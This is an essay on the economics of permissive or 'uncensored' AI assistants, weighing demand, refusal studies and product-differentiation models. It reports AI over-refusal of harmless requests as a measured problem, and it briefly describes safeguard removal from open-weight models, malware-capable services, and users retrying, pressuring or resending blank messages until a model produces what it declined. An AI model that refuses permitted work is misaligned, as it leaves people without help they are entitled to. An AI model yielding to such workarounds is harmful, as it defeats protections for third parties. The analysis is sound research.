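# Will someone always sell a less restricted AI assistant? Product differentiation and the market for permissive models

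## The claim that someone will always sell a less restricted assistant

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer requests in ordinary language, and people use them to write, program, look things up and talk. They differ in ability and in character, meaning the manner, values and limits that an assistant shows consistently across conversations. The limits are most visible in refusals, which are replies that decline all or part of a request. Companies set these limits differently, and a permissive assistant answers some kind of request that most leading assistants decline.

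A common claim about this market is that limits of this sort cannot last long. In its strongest form, the argument is that people differ in how strict they want an assistant to be, so a company that refuses requests leaves paying customers unserved. Anyone can download and cheaply adapt the materials needed to serve those customers, and the seller can be in any country. Somebody will therefore serve them, and the careful company will lose the business without preventing any of the use.

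Events in 2026 give this claim some support. On 31 August Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, launched a model that it advertises as AI that "doesn't say no". *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company made it by altering GLM-5.3, which the Chinese lab Z.ai had released for download earlier that month. Two weeks later, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) described Luciferus, a subscription service that the security firm Sophos had found on a hacking forum and judged capable of producing malware. These cases show that sellers can enter the market, but not how many customers they have or how well their products work. Abliteration also does not let its models produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

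The claim is easier to test in pieces:

1. Some users want an assistant with fewer restrictions.
2. Together they would pay enough to cover a seller's costs.
3. A seller can get a model that is good enough for them.
4. No outside party can stop the sale.

If all four hold, someone will fill the niche, a niche being a group of buyers whose tastes the main products serve badly. That one lab's restraint makes no difference does not yet follow. For that the argument needs a further premise:

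5. The use that the lab declines moves to the other seller instead of ceasing, and does as much harm there.

Buyers disagree about how strict an assistant should be, since a school and a crime novelist want different things. Economists call this horizontal differentiation, as opposed to vertical differentiation, where buyers agree on which product is better, as they mostly do about accuracy. A newcomer can find room beside much larger firms by differing in strictness, but if its model is weaker, its customers accept lower quality to get the strictness they want. Their payments have to cover the fixed cost, which is what the seller spends before serving anyone. The seller also depends on card networks, app stores and hosting firms, the gatekeepers through which it reaches and charges customers.

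The premise about displacement requires much more than the existence of a less restricted seller. The displacement rate is the share of declined use that moves to another supplier. For a refusal to make "no difference", that rate must be close to 100 per cent and the substitute must work about as well. A model can be "good enough" to find buyers and still be a poor replacement for the one that refused. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives availability elsewhere some weight but does not treat it as decisive. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic trains Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith include the "counterfactual impact" of an answer among the factors that affect how heavily a possible harm should weigh, along with the harm's severity, its breadth and whether anyone consented. They also write that Claude should hesitate to give step-by-step instructions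 for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find the information elsewhere.

### How an assistant gets its character

Developers build an assistant in stages that differ greatly in cost. The first, pre-training, uses vast quantities of text and other data to produce a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of responding. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

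A model learns what to decline during post-training. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then reward the replies they want and penalise the others. This stage needs far less computing power than the initial training, but it takes a good deal of human labour.

Labs disclose little about how they shape character, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version of the process. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malevolent ones. A larger model followed those statements while answering a set of prompts, and the researchers trained three small open models to prefer its answers to their own. They then trained each model further on reflections it wrote about its character and conversations it held with itself. To compare the models, they asked each to adopt one of two traits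 without naming it, had another model judge which trait it had picked, and ranked the traits over 25,000 such trials. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 afterwards, so models from three different companies had converged on much the same characters. Their scores on common tests of ability did not fall. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading ones, so the finding about ability may not fully apply to larger models.

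In the experiment, the caring, casual, sarcastic and poetic versions of the same model all declined to say where to buy steroids, each in its own voice. So a seller can change an assistant's manner without changing its limits, and can offer a ruder assistant that refuses just as much as a polite one.

After a model is trained, a business that builds a product on it can adjust its behaviour with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. Askell and Carlsmith allow such businesses to widen or narrow Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's policies. For example, a fiction app can permit depictions of violence, and an airline can rule out talk of the weather. OpenAI, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), separates a small set of hard rules, which neither businesses nor users can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. Changing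 the settings of an existing model can therefore meet some of the demand for a less restricted assistant without a new seller.

Filters, the outermost layer, are separate programs that scan requests and replies and block those that break a company's rules. A user may therefore get a refusal that the model did not generate.

A developer controls all of this only while the model runs on the developer's computers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can download such a model, run it, retrain it and leave out the filters. A version that a third party has altered to refuse less is called an uncensored derivative. Nobody can recall the weights after release, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy on open-weight models, treats this as central to their risk. The second key update to the *International AI Safety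 Report* (2025) put their lag behind the leading closed models at less than a year. Someone who starts from open weights skips the stage that costs hundreds of millions of dollars and changes only the part that is cheap to change. This is the main reason to take the premise about a good enough model seriously, although how much a lag of some months matters depends on what the customer wants done.

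### Four things that "uncensored" can mean

Sellers use the word "uncensored" for products that have little in common. It can refer to sexual content, political opinion and tone, professional or sensitive information, or help with serious harm. The premises have to be assessed separately for each category, because strong demand for erotic fiction is not evidence that anyone can profitably sell help with malware.

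Many people want sexual content from AI assistants, such as an explicit scene between two adult lovers in a novel. *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) dates this demand almost to the start of the generative AI boom in 2022. Companies can meet it cheaply because a passable story does not need a leading model. Chub, which Fortune described as an uncensored clone of the companion app Character.AI, made little money while it only hosted role-play scenarios that users had written. In July 2023 it launched its own chat service on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Written erotica about adults is legal in many countries, but sexual material involving minors can be a serious crime, and Chub's catalogue included a character described as a 13-year-old girl. OpenAI's rules of early 2025 made a similar distinction. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, sexual content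 involving minors was the only category prohibited in every form, while erotica was acceptable in suitable contexts. Demand and legality have not been enough to bring in OpenAI, the largest firm. *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced erotica for verified adults in October 2025 and dropped the plan in March 2026, after investors and staff raised safety concerns.

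To satisfy a user who types "write a savage satirical speech mocking our president", a seller mainly has to change the model's tone and political slant, which light retraining can do. Outright refusals on political subjects seem to be rare. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues, and the models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of the time. Repeating an encyclopaedia is a mild test, though, and models may well refuse satire or advocacy more often. The Associated Press, in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), reported a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. China requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values",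 while the United States government announced in July 2025 that it would buy only models it considers "ideologically neutral". An assistant that speaks freely about Taiwan is therefore permissive by the standards of the Chinese market but ordinary in the United States.

Some buyers want professional or sensitive information, such as a nurse who asks, "Which doses of this medicine are dangerous?" People with such questions usually have a legitimate purpose and sometimes an employer's budget. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Wright reports, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology, and Abliteration now markets its model to people who test computer systems for weaknesses. These buyers are harder to satisfy than readers of erotica because they need correct answers and lose more by using a weaker model. American law does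 little to stop sellers, since no federal rule requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

Some buyers want help with serious harm, such as writing a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. These buyers are presumably few, and they hide. Evidence of such use is mostly anecdotal, because developers cannot monitor open-weight models that run on users' own machines. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The hardest of these tasks also call for the most capable models, which outside sellers are least able to match. And because the customer's purpose is a crime, the seller risks prosecution and has good reason to avoid ordinary shops and payment systems.

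The difficult line to draw is between professional information and serious harm, because a tester checking a company's defences and an intruder planning to breach them may type identical words. Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining the same message sent by 1,000 users and choosing the best single policy for all of them; some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Under such a policy, a refusal that stops the intruder also gives the tester a reason to look for another supplier.

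### Why people want fewer restrictions, and why others want them kept

The simplest argument for loosening restrictions is that adults should be free to decide for themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the erotica plan on this ground, saying that his company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). Writers also complain that an assistant that avoids abuse, crime and torture is of little use to them, because serious fiction deals with those subjects. Askell and Carlsmith accept that such work is valuable but warn that some people will use a story as cover for a harmful request.

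Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, annoys even people who want nothing controversial. Anthropic concedes that this is a problem. Askell and Carlsmith call the risk of too much caution "just as real" as the risk of harm, and they list faults to avoid, including lecturing people who did not ask for moral guidance and citing very unlikely harms.

Distrust of a company's politics is harder to answer with better engineering, because the complaint is about who sets the limits. OpenAI promised "intellectual freedom" in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Yet Dai and colleagues found that its GPT-5 model began to refuse some material on medication abortion that September, at about the time Texas legislators passed a bill exposing people who mail the drugs to lawsuits. The researchers do not claim that one caused the other, and a user who noticed the change would have had no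 way to find out. Eric Hartford, who makes uncensored models, argues that built-in limits obstruct creative work, narrow the range of views and take control away from the user. He adds that nobody should use such models to make bombs, but a maker who has removed the limits and published the model cannot enforce that. The rebuttal that Hartford had GPT-4 write for his blog relied on the same risk of misuse.

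The appeal to autonomy fails when third parties are harmed. An adult's freedom to read what he likes does not extend to the computer, photograph or safety of someone who has not consented. This objection is strong against help with serious harm but very weak against a love scene in a novel.

A company that offers adults a less restricted assistant has to work out which users are adults. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that OpenAI's plan to allow erotica would "backfire hard" because parents would not trust its age filters. OpenAI replied that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would treat them as under 18 when in doubt. That protects more children but also refuses some adults, who then have to prove their age or use another assistant.

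Dependence affects the users themselves. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and less contact with other people, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An assistant can foster attachment without writing anything explicit, so explicitness may be the wrong thing to worry about here. Amanda Askell complained, in a post that 404 Media quoted, that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025, users protested at the loss of friendships and romances, and almost 6,000 people signed a petition to keep the old model "regardless of performance benchmarks". Critics can cite this as dependence, but a seller would value such loyal customers. The protest is also evidence against the idea that one assistant easily replaces another, since these users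 had a newer model available and wanted the old one back.

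## How much users want fewer refusals

When an assistant refuses a request, some users are annoyed but carry on, some take the request to another assistant, and some may pay for one that does not refuse. Annoyance is enough to support the premise that users want fewer restrictions, but a seller's revenue depends on whether users pay, and the displacement rate depends on whether the declined request reaches another supplier. Most of the research measures annoyance, which is the easiest reaction to observe because it shows within a single conversation.

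### Votes on refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, type a request, read replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which matched the hand labels 88 per cent of the time on replies held back for testing. The classifier sorted replies into ordinary answers, answers with a disclaimer, ethical refusals (which cite safety, law or propriety) and technical refusals (such as a reply that the model has no access to live gold prices).

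Ordinary answers won 36 per cent of their comparisons, technical refusals 16 per cent and ethical refusals 8 per cent. Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of the time. After Pasch controlled for differences between the models and for the length and relevance of the replies, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one. People apparently mind being refused on ethical grounds more than being told that the model is unable to help.

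The votes probably overstate how much refusals matter commercially. A voter sees the refusal next to a reply that usually contains something useful, and can choose the useful one without any extra effort. In ordinary use, the user sees only one answer, and finding another takes some effort. Visitors to a model-testing site are also unusual, since some come to probe what the models will do.

Much of the dislike concerned over-refusal. About 70 per cent of the ethical refusals answered prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe, including light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Those refusals lost 55 per cent of their comparisons, compared with 43 per cent for refusals of flagged prompts. The tool can miss harmful prompts, so 70 per cent is only a rough estimate of the share of refusals that were mistakes. A lab could remove a good part of this dislike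 without permitting anything it wants to prevent. Some demand for fewer refusals would remain, because refusals of flagged prompts won only 11 per cent of the time.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from the same site, by then called LMArena, to estimate how refusals affect competition. They fitted a discrete choice model, which infers from users' choices how much they care about the quality of replies and the risk of a refusal. Closed models, which only their developers can run or alter, gave better replies and had larger market shares, but they also refused more, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. The estimates suggest that if every model had to apply the same rules, the market could become more concentrated in favour of closed models.

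Horizontal differentiation predicts this pattern. It is also the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how users choose between suppliers. But the market shares are calculated from votes between free replies, and nobody in the data had to switch services.

### What users do after a refusal

In a log of real conversations with Koala, an early open model, users were about 3 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, after adjustment for what they had asked. The unadjusted difference is 21 points, but it is misleading because people who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever reply they get.

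Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, made that adjustment by exploiting the randomness in how models write. A model picks each word partly by chance, so it may refuse a request on one occasion and grant the identical request on another. If chance decides which of two users gets the refusal, a difference in what they do next can be put down to the refusal. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and keep those whose opening message a moderation tool scores as at least slightly risky.
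2. Have a language model judge whether the assistant's first reply was a refusal, and record whether the user then sent another message.
3. Convert each opening message into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, so that software can recognise near-identical requests.
4. Use similar conversations to estimate how likely the assistant was to refuse each request, and how likely the user would have been to continue after an answer.
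5. Compare what refused users did with that second estimate, and correct for the errors it makes on conversations where the assistant did answer.

This produces τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1], where T = 1 means the conversation began with a refusal. Y(1) is 1 if the user would continue after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for an answer. Only one of the two can be observed in any conversation, so step 4 has to estimate the other.

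Kireyev works through the calculation for one request. The log contains ten copies of a message asking GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model released in November 2023, for an episode of *Encanto* in which Mirabel hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. For one of the refusals, the estimated chance that the user would have continued after an answer was 29.3 per cent. The user left, so the conversation counts as a shortfall of 0.293. The user who got the episode also left, despite an estimated 37.1 per cent chance of staying. This suggests that the estimates for such requests are too high, so the correction in step 5 attributes fewer of the departures to refusals. Across all 36,410 of the model's conversations, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 13.4 percentage points.

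Kireyev applied the method to 19 combinations of model and log, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by between 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 17.4 points for the original GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. The estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was very close to zero and had a narrow margin of error, so refusals by that model seem to have made little difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, the plausible range ran from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 22.2, which is too wide to show whether refusals made users more or less likely to continue.

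The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, and developers have since replaced every model in them with much stronger ones. The measured effect shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8, but the margins of error overlap so much that the decline could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that refusals can make people leave a conversation, but we can't infer much from them about how often that happens now. Customers' complaints about Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 suggest that refusals still annoy people.

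The method also works only for requests that a model treats inconsistently. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 refused 68 per cent of the risky requests it received, and did so predictably enough that Kireyev had too few comparable answers for a precise estimate. If a model always refuses a request, Kireyev has no answer to compare with the refusal, yet users most need another supplier for those requests.

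Users who leave a conversation after a refusal may keep using the product. About 93 per cent of the GPT-4 Turbo conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once in the data, and some users who gave up after a refusal simply opened a new conversation and pasted in the same message. Others kept trying in the same conversation, which was easier than switching to another assistant. Among users who wrote something after being refused, 58 per cent retried or rephrased the request, and another 20 per cent tried to trick or pressure the model into complying. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 per cent of the messages that followed a refusal were blank, which made the model produce another reply. In a spot check, that reply often contained what the model had just declined to write.

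### Better refusals instead of fewer

Part of the annoyance comes from how assistants refuse. In Pasch's data, each standard deviation of extra length in an ethical refusal was associated with a win rate about 9 points higher. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still helped won 27 per cent of the time against ordinary answers, compared with 4 per cent for outright refusals. These are correlations, and longer refusals may have won more often because they offered an alternative.

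Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested the wording in an experiment. They recruited 480 people in the United States and showed each of them eight requests, together with a motive to imagine. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Each request received one of five prepared replies:

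- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that pointed to a safer topic
- a vague, general answer that left out anything the user could act on
- a full answer

Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and frustration, and said how willing they were to use the assistant again.

Participants preferred full answers, even when the motive they had been given was malicious, and liked flat refusals least. The vague answer came closest to the full one, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction and willingness to return. Yet the nine models the researchers tested, from several companies, seldom gave vague answers. Reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked the vague answer last, so training may be steering assistants away from the kind of refusal that users mind least.

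Some participants may have liked the vague answer because they did not notice that it was a refusal. It was written to look cooperative and did not admit to holding anything back. Someone with a real problem would find out later, when the advice turned out to be useless, but a rating given right after a single exchange cannot capture that. Openly suggesting a safer topic is more honest, but participants rated it lower.

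Explaining a refusal helps most when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each read an AI system's replies to 18 questions, of which none, two or four were refusals. The system declined because it lacked information or had found conflicting information, so the experiment bears only indirectly on refusals made for safety. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. A lab whose assistant refuses often therefore cannot expect better wording to make users much more satisfied with its refusals.

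Although people disliked individual refusals, their average ratings of the system for competence, trust, usefulness and intention to use it again were much the same whether it refused or not. The exception was people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated systems that refused about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. This fits the idea of a niche, in which most users tolerate occasional refusals and a minority mind them a good deal.

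Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. A weaker but more permissive assistant could therefore satisfy people even when it gives them wrong answers.

### How many users this concerns

Refusals affect a small part of general use. Ethical refusals made up 2.7 per cent of the replies in Pasch's study. In ordinary WildChat traffic, where people used OpenAI's models free of charge, Kireyev found that refusals of any kind made up 4.2 per cent of GPT-4o's replies and 1.9 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's. In 14,848 conversations, GPT-4o refused 540 opening requests that scored as risky, and each refusal lowered the chance of another message by 7.6 percentage points. Refusals therefore cut short about 41 conversations, or roughly 3 in every 1,000. This rough estimate leaves out refusals of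 requests with no risk score and refusals later in a conversation, so the true figure is probably higher, but it would have to be many times higher for refusals to be a common reason for stopping.

A larger group of users wants role-play, which covers interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets users choose among more than 300 models from different companies. The researchers could not read the requests and relied on software that sorted a small sample by topic. Role-play accounted for about 52 per cent of the tokens processed by open-weight models.

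The same study's figures suggest that role-play made up well over twice as large a share of open-weight use as of closed use. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens, so their role-play came to some 17 per cent of the platform's traffic. Closed models handled about 42 per cent of all role-play in late 2025, which works out at 12 or 13 per cent of total traffic and just under a fifth of the closed models' own. The figures come from slightly different periods, so the calculation is approximate. Closed models' share of role-play had fallen quickly, from around 70 per cent in May 2025.

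A minority of role-play is sexual. The software classified 15.4 per cent of role-play tokens as adult content and nearly 60 per cent as role-playing games. If the same proportions hold for open-weight models, explicit role-play makes up about 8 per cent of their traffic.

Users partly create these differences by sorting themselves among products. Someone who learns that one assistant won't write an explicit scene stops asking it and goes to a model that will. The permissive model then gets far more of these requests than the strict one, even if the two companies started with identical customers. A mainstream assistant may therefore get few such requests only because people have given up asking it. OpenRouter's figures also miss people who run models on their own computers and people who use companion apps that don't buy model access through OpenRouter.

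In other ways, the open-weight figure overstates unmet demand. It measures share of text rather than number of people, and a long role-play session uses a great deal of text because the software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message. OpenRouter's customers include many developers and enthusiasts, who are unlike the general public. Some choose open models because they are cheap or easy to customise. Aubakirova and colleagues think weaker content filters also attract users, but they cannot separate that effect from price with their data. People already using a permissive model also have a supplier, so a new seller would have to win them from it or find people whom nobody serves.

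### Switching and paying

Users can take some requests to another model and still keep their usual one. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), another study of OpenRouter data, looks at people who use several models at once, and finds that some new models mainly bring in new users while others take demand from rivals. A novelist might keep a ChatGPT subscription for research and use an open model for violent scenes. OpenAI would then lose the request but keep the subscription, so even a high displacement rate need not reduce a careful lab's revenue much. The open model's supplier would get only a small part of the novelist's use.

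Switching is easy on OpenRouter, where customers can choose another model without opening a new account. Aubakirova and colleagues found that strong new open models could gain substantial traffic there within weeks. Switching is harder for people whose assistant stores months of their conversations or whose employer chose the software. Researchers could measure switching most clearly after a provider abruptly changed its rules, by comparing what the same users did before and after.

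None of the studies of refusals measures how much people would pay to avoid them. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to use an assistant again, a question they could answer without spending money. Kireyev and Vitorino weighed refusals against reply quality, but the voters in their data did not give up money or a service they relied on. A direct test would offer people subscriptions that differed in price, ability and strictness, and use their choices to estimate how much more they would pay for fewer refusals of a particular kind.

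Until someone runs such a test, the best evidence of users' willingness to pay is indirect. OpenRouter generally charges by the token, so its role-play traffic shows that people, or the apps they use, spend money on models that will play a character. It does not show that they would pay more for a permissive model than for an equally good strict one. The traffic comes mostly from fiction and games. Security testers and medical staff may be willing to pay much more, but so far the evidence from them consists of complaints.

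## When unmet demand brings in a new seller

A new seller will enter the market to serve people who dislike refusals only if doing so is profitable. It has to recover its fixed cost from a group that may be small, and win those people from an assistant that may be better at nearly everything else. Economists have studied this problem for about a century, using examples such as shops, cider and breakfast cereal, and they are less confident than people who say somebody will always fill a gap. In his survey *The Economics of Product Variety*, Lancaster writes that markets with even slight economies of scale will not in general supply all the variety people want, because making fewer versions in larger numbers is cheaper.

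### Where sellers place their products

In *Stability in Competition*, Hotelling (1929) imagined two shops on a street, with customers spread evenly along it. Each customer buys one unit from whichever shop is cheaper, counting the price and the cost of carrying the goods home. Position on the street can stand for any quality on which tastes differ, such as the sourness of cider, one of Hotelling's own examples. For AI assistants, it can stand for strictness, and the carrying cost becomes the annoyance of using an assistant that is stricter or looser than the user would like.

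A shop that raises its price a little loses only the customers near the boundary between the two shops. Earlier economists had assumed that every buyer would rush to the cheapest seller, so that price-cutting never ended. Hotelling showed that gradual switching can produce stable prices. Let the street have length ℓ, let the shops stand at distances a and b from its two ends, and let t be the cost of carrying the goods one unit of distance. If production costs nothing, the shops charge

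t(ℓ + (a − b)/3) and t(ℓ − (a − b)/3).

In Hotelling's numerical example, ℓ is 35, a is 4, b is 1 and t is 1. The shops then charge 36 and 34 and serve 18 and 17 units of the street.

Hotelling then let the second shop choose its site. As it moves towards its rival, it keeps the customers behind it and gains some of those in between, so he concluded that it would settle almost next door. With both shops in the middle, people at the ends travel half the street, although shops at the quarter points would put everyone within a quarter of the street of a shop. A third shop would also join the cluster, on its outer edge. Hotelling saw the same "excessive sameness" in furniture, churches and party platforms. He thought the tendency would be weaker, but still present, where distant customers buy less.

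On this account, AI companies would offer about equally strict assistants, and a newcomer's would be only slightly more permissive than the others. People who wanted something very different would have to settle for one of these.

Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the argument contained a mistake. When two shops stand close together, either can take the whole market by cutting its price slightly. The other then does the same, so no pair of prices is stable. If the shops are equally far from the centre, stable prices exist only when each stands within a quarter of the street's length from its own end. Hotelling's formulas do not apply to shops nearer the centre than that, so they cannot show that the shops end up side by side.

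The three economists then changed one assumption. They let a buyer's dissatisfaction rise with the square of the distance between the product and the buyer's taste, so doubling the distance quadruples the dissatisfaction. With this change, stable prices exist wherever the shops are, and each shop earns more by moving away from the other until they reach opposite ends of the street. A shop that moved closer would still gain customers if prices stayed the same, but its rival would cut its price, and the shop would lose more from that cut than it gained from the extra customers.

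D'Aspremont and his co-authors offer this as a counterexample to Hotelling, not as a general law. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends largely on whether sellers compete on price. If assistants are free, or all cost the same, sellers have no price war to avoid and the middle of the market remains attractive. A startup that charges for its assistant and cannot survive a price war with the large labs has good reason to make it much more permissive than theirs.

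### A worked example

In this invented market, one million people each pay for one assistant a month. Their tastes are spread evenly from 0, for those who want the limits of a mainstream assistant, to 1, for those who want a permissive one. One company sells a mainstream assistant positioned at 0 on this scale, and another sells a permissive assistant positioned at 1. Using an assistant at the opposite end of the scale from their taste causes a buyer annoyance equivalent to losing t = $20 a month, and smaller mismatches cause proportionally less. The mainstream assistant is also more capable, which every buyer values at D dollars a month. In the terms introduced earlier, t measures horizontal differentiation and D measures vertical differentiation.

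Write v for the value of the permissive assistant to someone whose taste it fits exactly, and p_m and p_p for the mainstream and permissive prices. A buyer with taste x then gets:

- v + D − p_m − tx from the mainstream assistant
- v − p_p − t(1 − x) from the permissive one

The two amounts are equal when D + p_p − p_m = t(2x − 1), which means that the undecided buyer is at x = 1/2 + (D + p_p − p_m)/(2t). Everyone with a higher x chooses the permissive assistant, so

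permissive share = 1/2 − (D + p_p − p_m)/(2t).

The formula is the same if annoyance rises with the square of the mismatch, because tx² − t(1 − x)² also equals t(2x − 1).

With equal prices and equally able models, each company gets half the market. If prices stay equal, the permissive seller's share falls by 2.5 percentage points for each dollar of its rival's quality lead, D. It has 10 per cent of the market at D = $16 and none at D = $20. At $20, even the buyer at 1 would give up ability worth $20 to avoid $20 of annoyance, and everyone else would lose by switching. A large enough quality lead therefore keeps a permissive seller out, however low its startup costs are.

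If the seller keeps $5 a month from each customer after paying for that customer's computing, its 100,000 customers at D = $16 bring in $6 million a year. An adapted model costing $1 million would need only about 16,700 customers to break even within a year. A frontier model costing $1 billion would need 16.7 million, in a market of one million. Even with five years to recover the money, the seller would need more than three times as many customers as the market contains. The claim that someone will always sell to these customers therefore depends on new sellers being able to adapt a model that somebody else has paid to train.

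The result also depends on tastes and prices. In the table, D stays at $16 and both companies spend the same amount to serve a customer.

| Invented case | Permissive share | Monthly margin per customer | Total margin per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even tastes, equal prices | 10% | $5.00 | $6.0 million |
| Tastes thin out towards the permissive end | 1% | $5.00 | $0.6 million |
| 3% of buyers at the permissive end, the rest at 0 | 3% | up to $9.00 | up to $3.2 million |
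| Permissive seller chooses its best price | 11.25% | $4.50 | $6.1 million |
| Rivalry pushes the mainstream price down to cost | 5% | $2.00 | $1.2 million |
| One mainstream firm, both prices free to change | 36.7% | $14.67 | $64.5 million |

At equal prices and D = $16, only buyers beyond 0.9 choose the permissive assistant. If the number of buyers falls steadily from the mainstream end of the scale to zero at the permissive end, just 1 per cent are beyond that point, and the seller cannot recover even $1 million in a year. The evidence on refusals suggests that general users cluster near the mainstream end, since refusals interrupt few of their conversations and most people seem to tolerate them. A small group with strong and similar tastes is worth more to a seller than a thin spread of mildly dissatisfied people. The 3 per cent in the third row would stay with the permissive assistant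 even if it cost almost $4 more than the mainstream one, because it saves them $20 of annoyance and they give up only $16 of ability.

Competition among the leading labs can make it harder for a new permissive seller to win customers. If the mainstream price stays where it is, the permissive seller does best by lowering its own slightly, which changes little. If several mainstream companies compete until their price only covers the cost of serving a customer, the permissive seller has to charge less and still loses half its customers. If they charge $4 less than cost, perhaps to attract users, it loses all of them. In the last row, by contrast, a single mainstream firm makes more by charging its loyal customers a high price than by defending its share, which leaves plenty of room for a newcomer. That case assumes people keep buying however high prices go, and the AI market has several strong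 mainstream companies, so the row with rivalry is probably the better guide.

In a real market, both D and the annoyance would vary by use. D is probably much smaller for a love scene than for a security tester's code. Someone who wants only what the mainstream assistant refuses gets no benefit from its lead in ability.

In the example, each person also uses only one assistant. If people instead keep a mainstream subscription and add a permissive model, the permissive model only has to be worth its price for the requests that the mainstream one declines, so entry is easier than the formula suggests.

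### How many products a market can support

To find out how many sellers a market has room for, Salop (1979), in *Monopolistic Competition With Outside Goods*, replaced Hotelling's street with a circle, which has no ends to complicate the calculation. Suppose L buyers live evenly around a circle of length 1, and n equally good sellers stand at equal distances from one another. Each seller pays a fixed cost F to enter. The number of sellers then follows in four steps:

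1. Neighbouring sellers are 1/n apart, and competition between them leaves each with a margin of t/n on every sale.
2. Each seller serves L/n buyers.
3. It therefore earns tL/n² before paying its fixed cost.
4. New sellers keep arriving until those earnings only just cover F, which gives n = √(tL/F).

If the number of sellers doubles, each has half as many customers and half the margin, so each earns a quarter as much. The number of products therefore rises more slowly than the fixed cost falls. If the fixed cost drops to a hundredth of what it was, the market supports ten times as many products.

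In the worked example, which uses invented figures, a full mismatch costs a buyer $240 a year and there are one million buyers. If each seller has a fixed cost of $1 million a year, the market can support about 15 sellers. At $1 billion, not even two competing sellers could survive, since each would earn only $60 million before paying the fixed cost. But all sellers in Salop's model are equally good, and 15 adapted models that were worse than a mainstream assistant would not divide the market evenly with it.

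Barro (2024), in *Markups and Entry in a Circular Hotelling Model*, lets people buy less as the price rises and finds that the distance between neighbouring sellers still follows a square-root rule. In his model, that distance does not depend on the length of the circle, so a market that gains people with new tastes supports proportionally more products. If a market instead gains people with the same tastes as existing buyers, the number of products in Salop's model grows only with the square root of the number of people. So if AI spreads mainly among people who want an ordinary assistant, permissive products will multiply more slowly than users.

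A new seller can attract people who previously bought nothing, or take customers from its neighbours, the sellers of similar products. Salop's model includes both kinds of customer by letting people spend their money on something else entirely. In the model, a price cut attracts non-buyers twice as fast as it attracts a neighbour's customers, because customers farther from the seller are also closer to the neighbour. When products crowd together, most of a newcomer's sales come from its neighbours. The newcomer earns income from those sales, but society gains little from them, and free entry produces twice as many products as would be efficient.

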